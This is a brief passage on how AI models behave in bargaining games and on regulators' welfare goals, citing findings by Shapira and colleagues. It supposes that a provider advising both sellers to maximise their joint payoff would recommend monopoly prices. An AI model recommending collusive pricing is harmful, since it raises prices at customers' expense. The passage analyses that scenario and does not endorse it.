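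Regulators could make that decision, but they need a welfare function too. Shapira and colleagues found that new models often improved results when the regulator aimed for efficiency and often worsened them when it aimed for fairness. In their bargaining games, "fairness" means an even split between the two principals, so two sellers who divided a monopoly profit equally would count as perfectly fair.

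The answer may also depend on whom a model serves. A provider that advised both sellers and maximised its clients' total payoff would have reason to recommend monopoly prices. If it also advised all their customers and gave their losses equal weight, it would have reason to recommend selling at cost.
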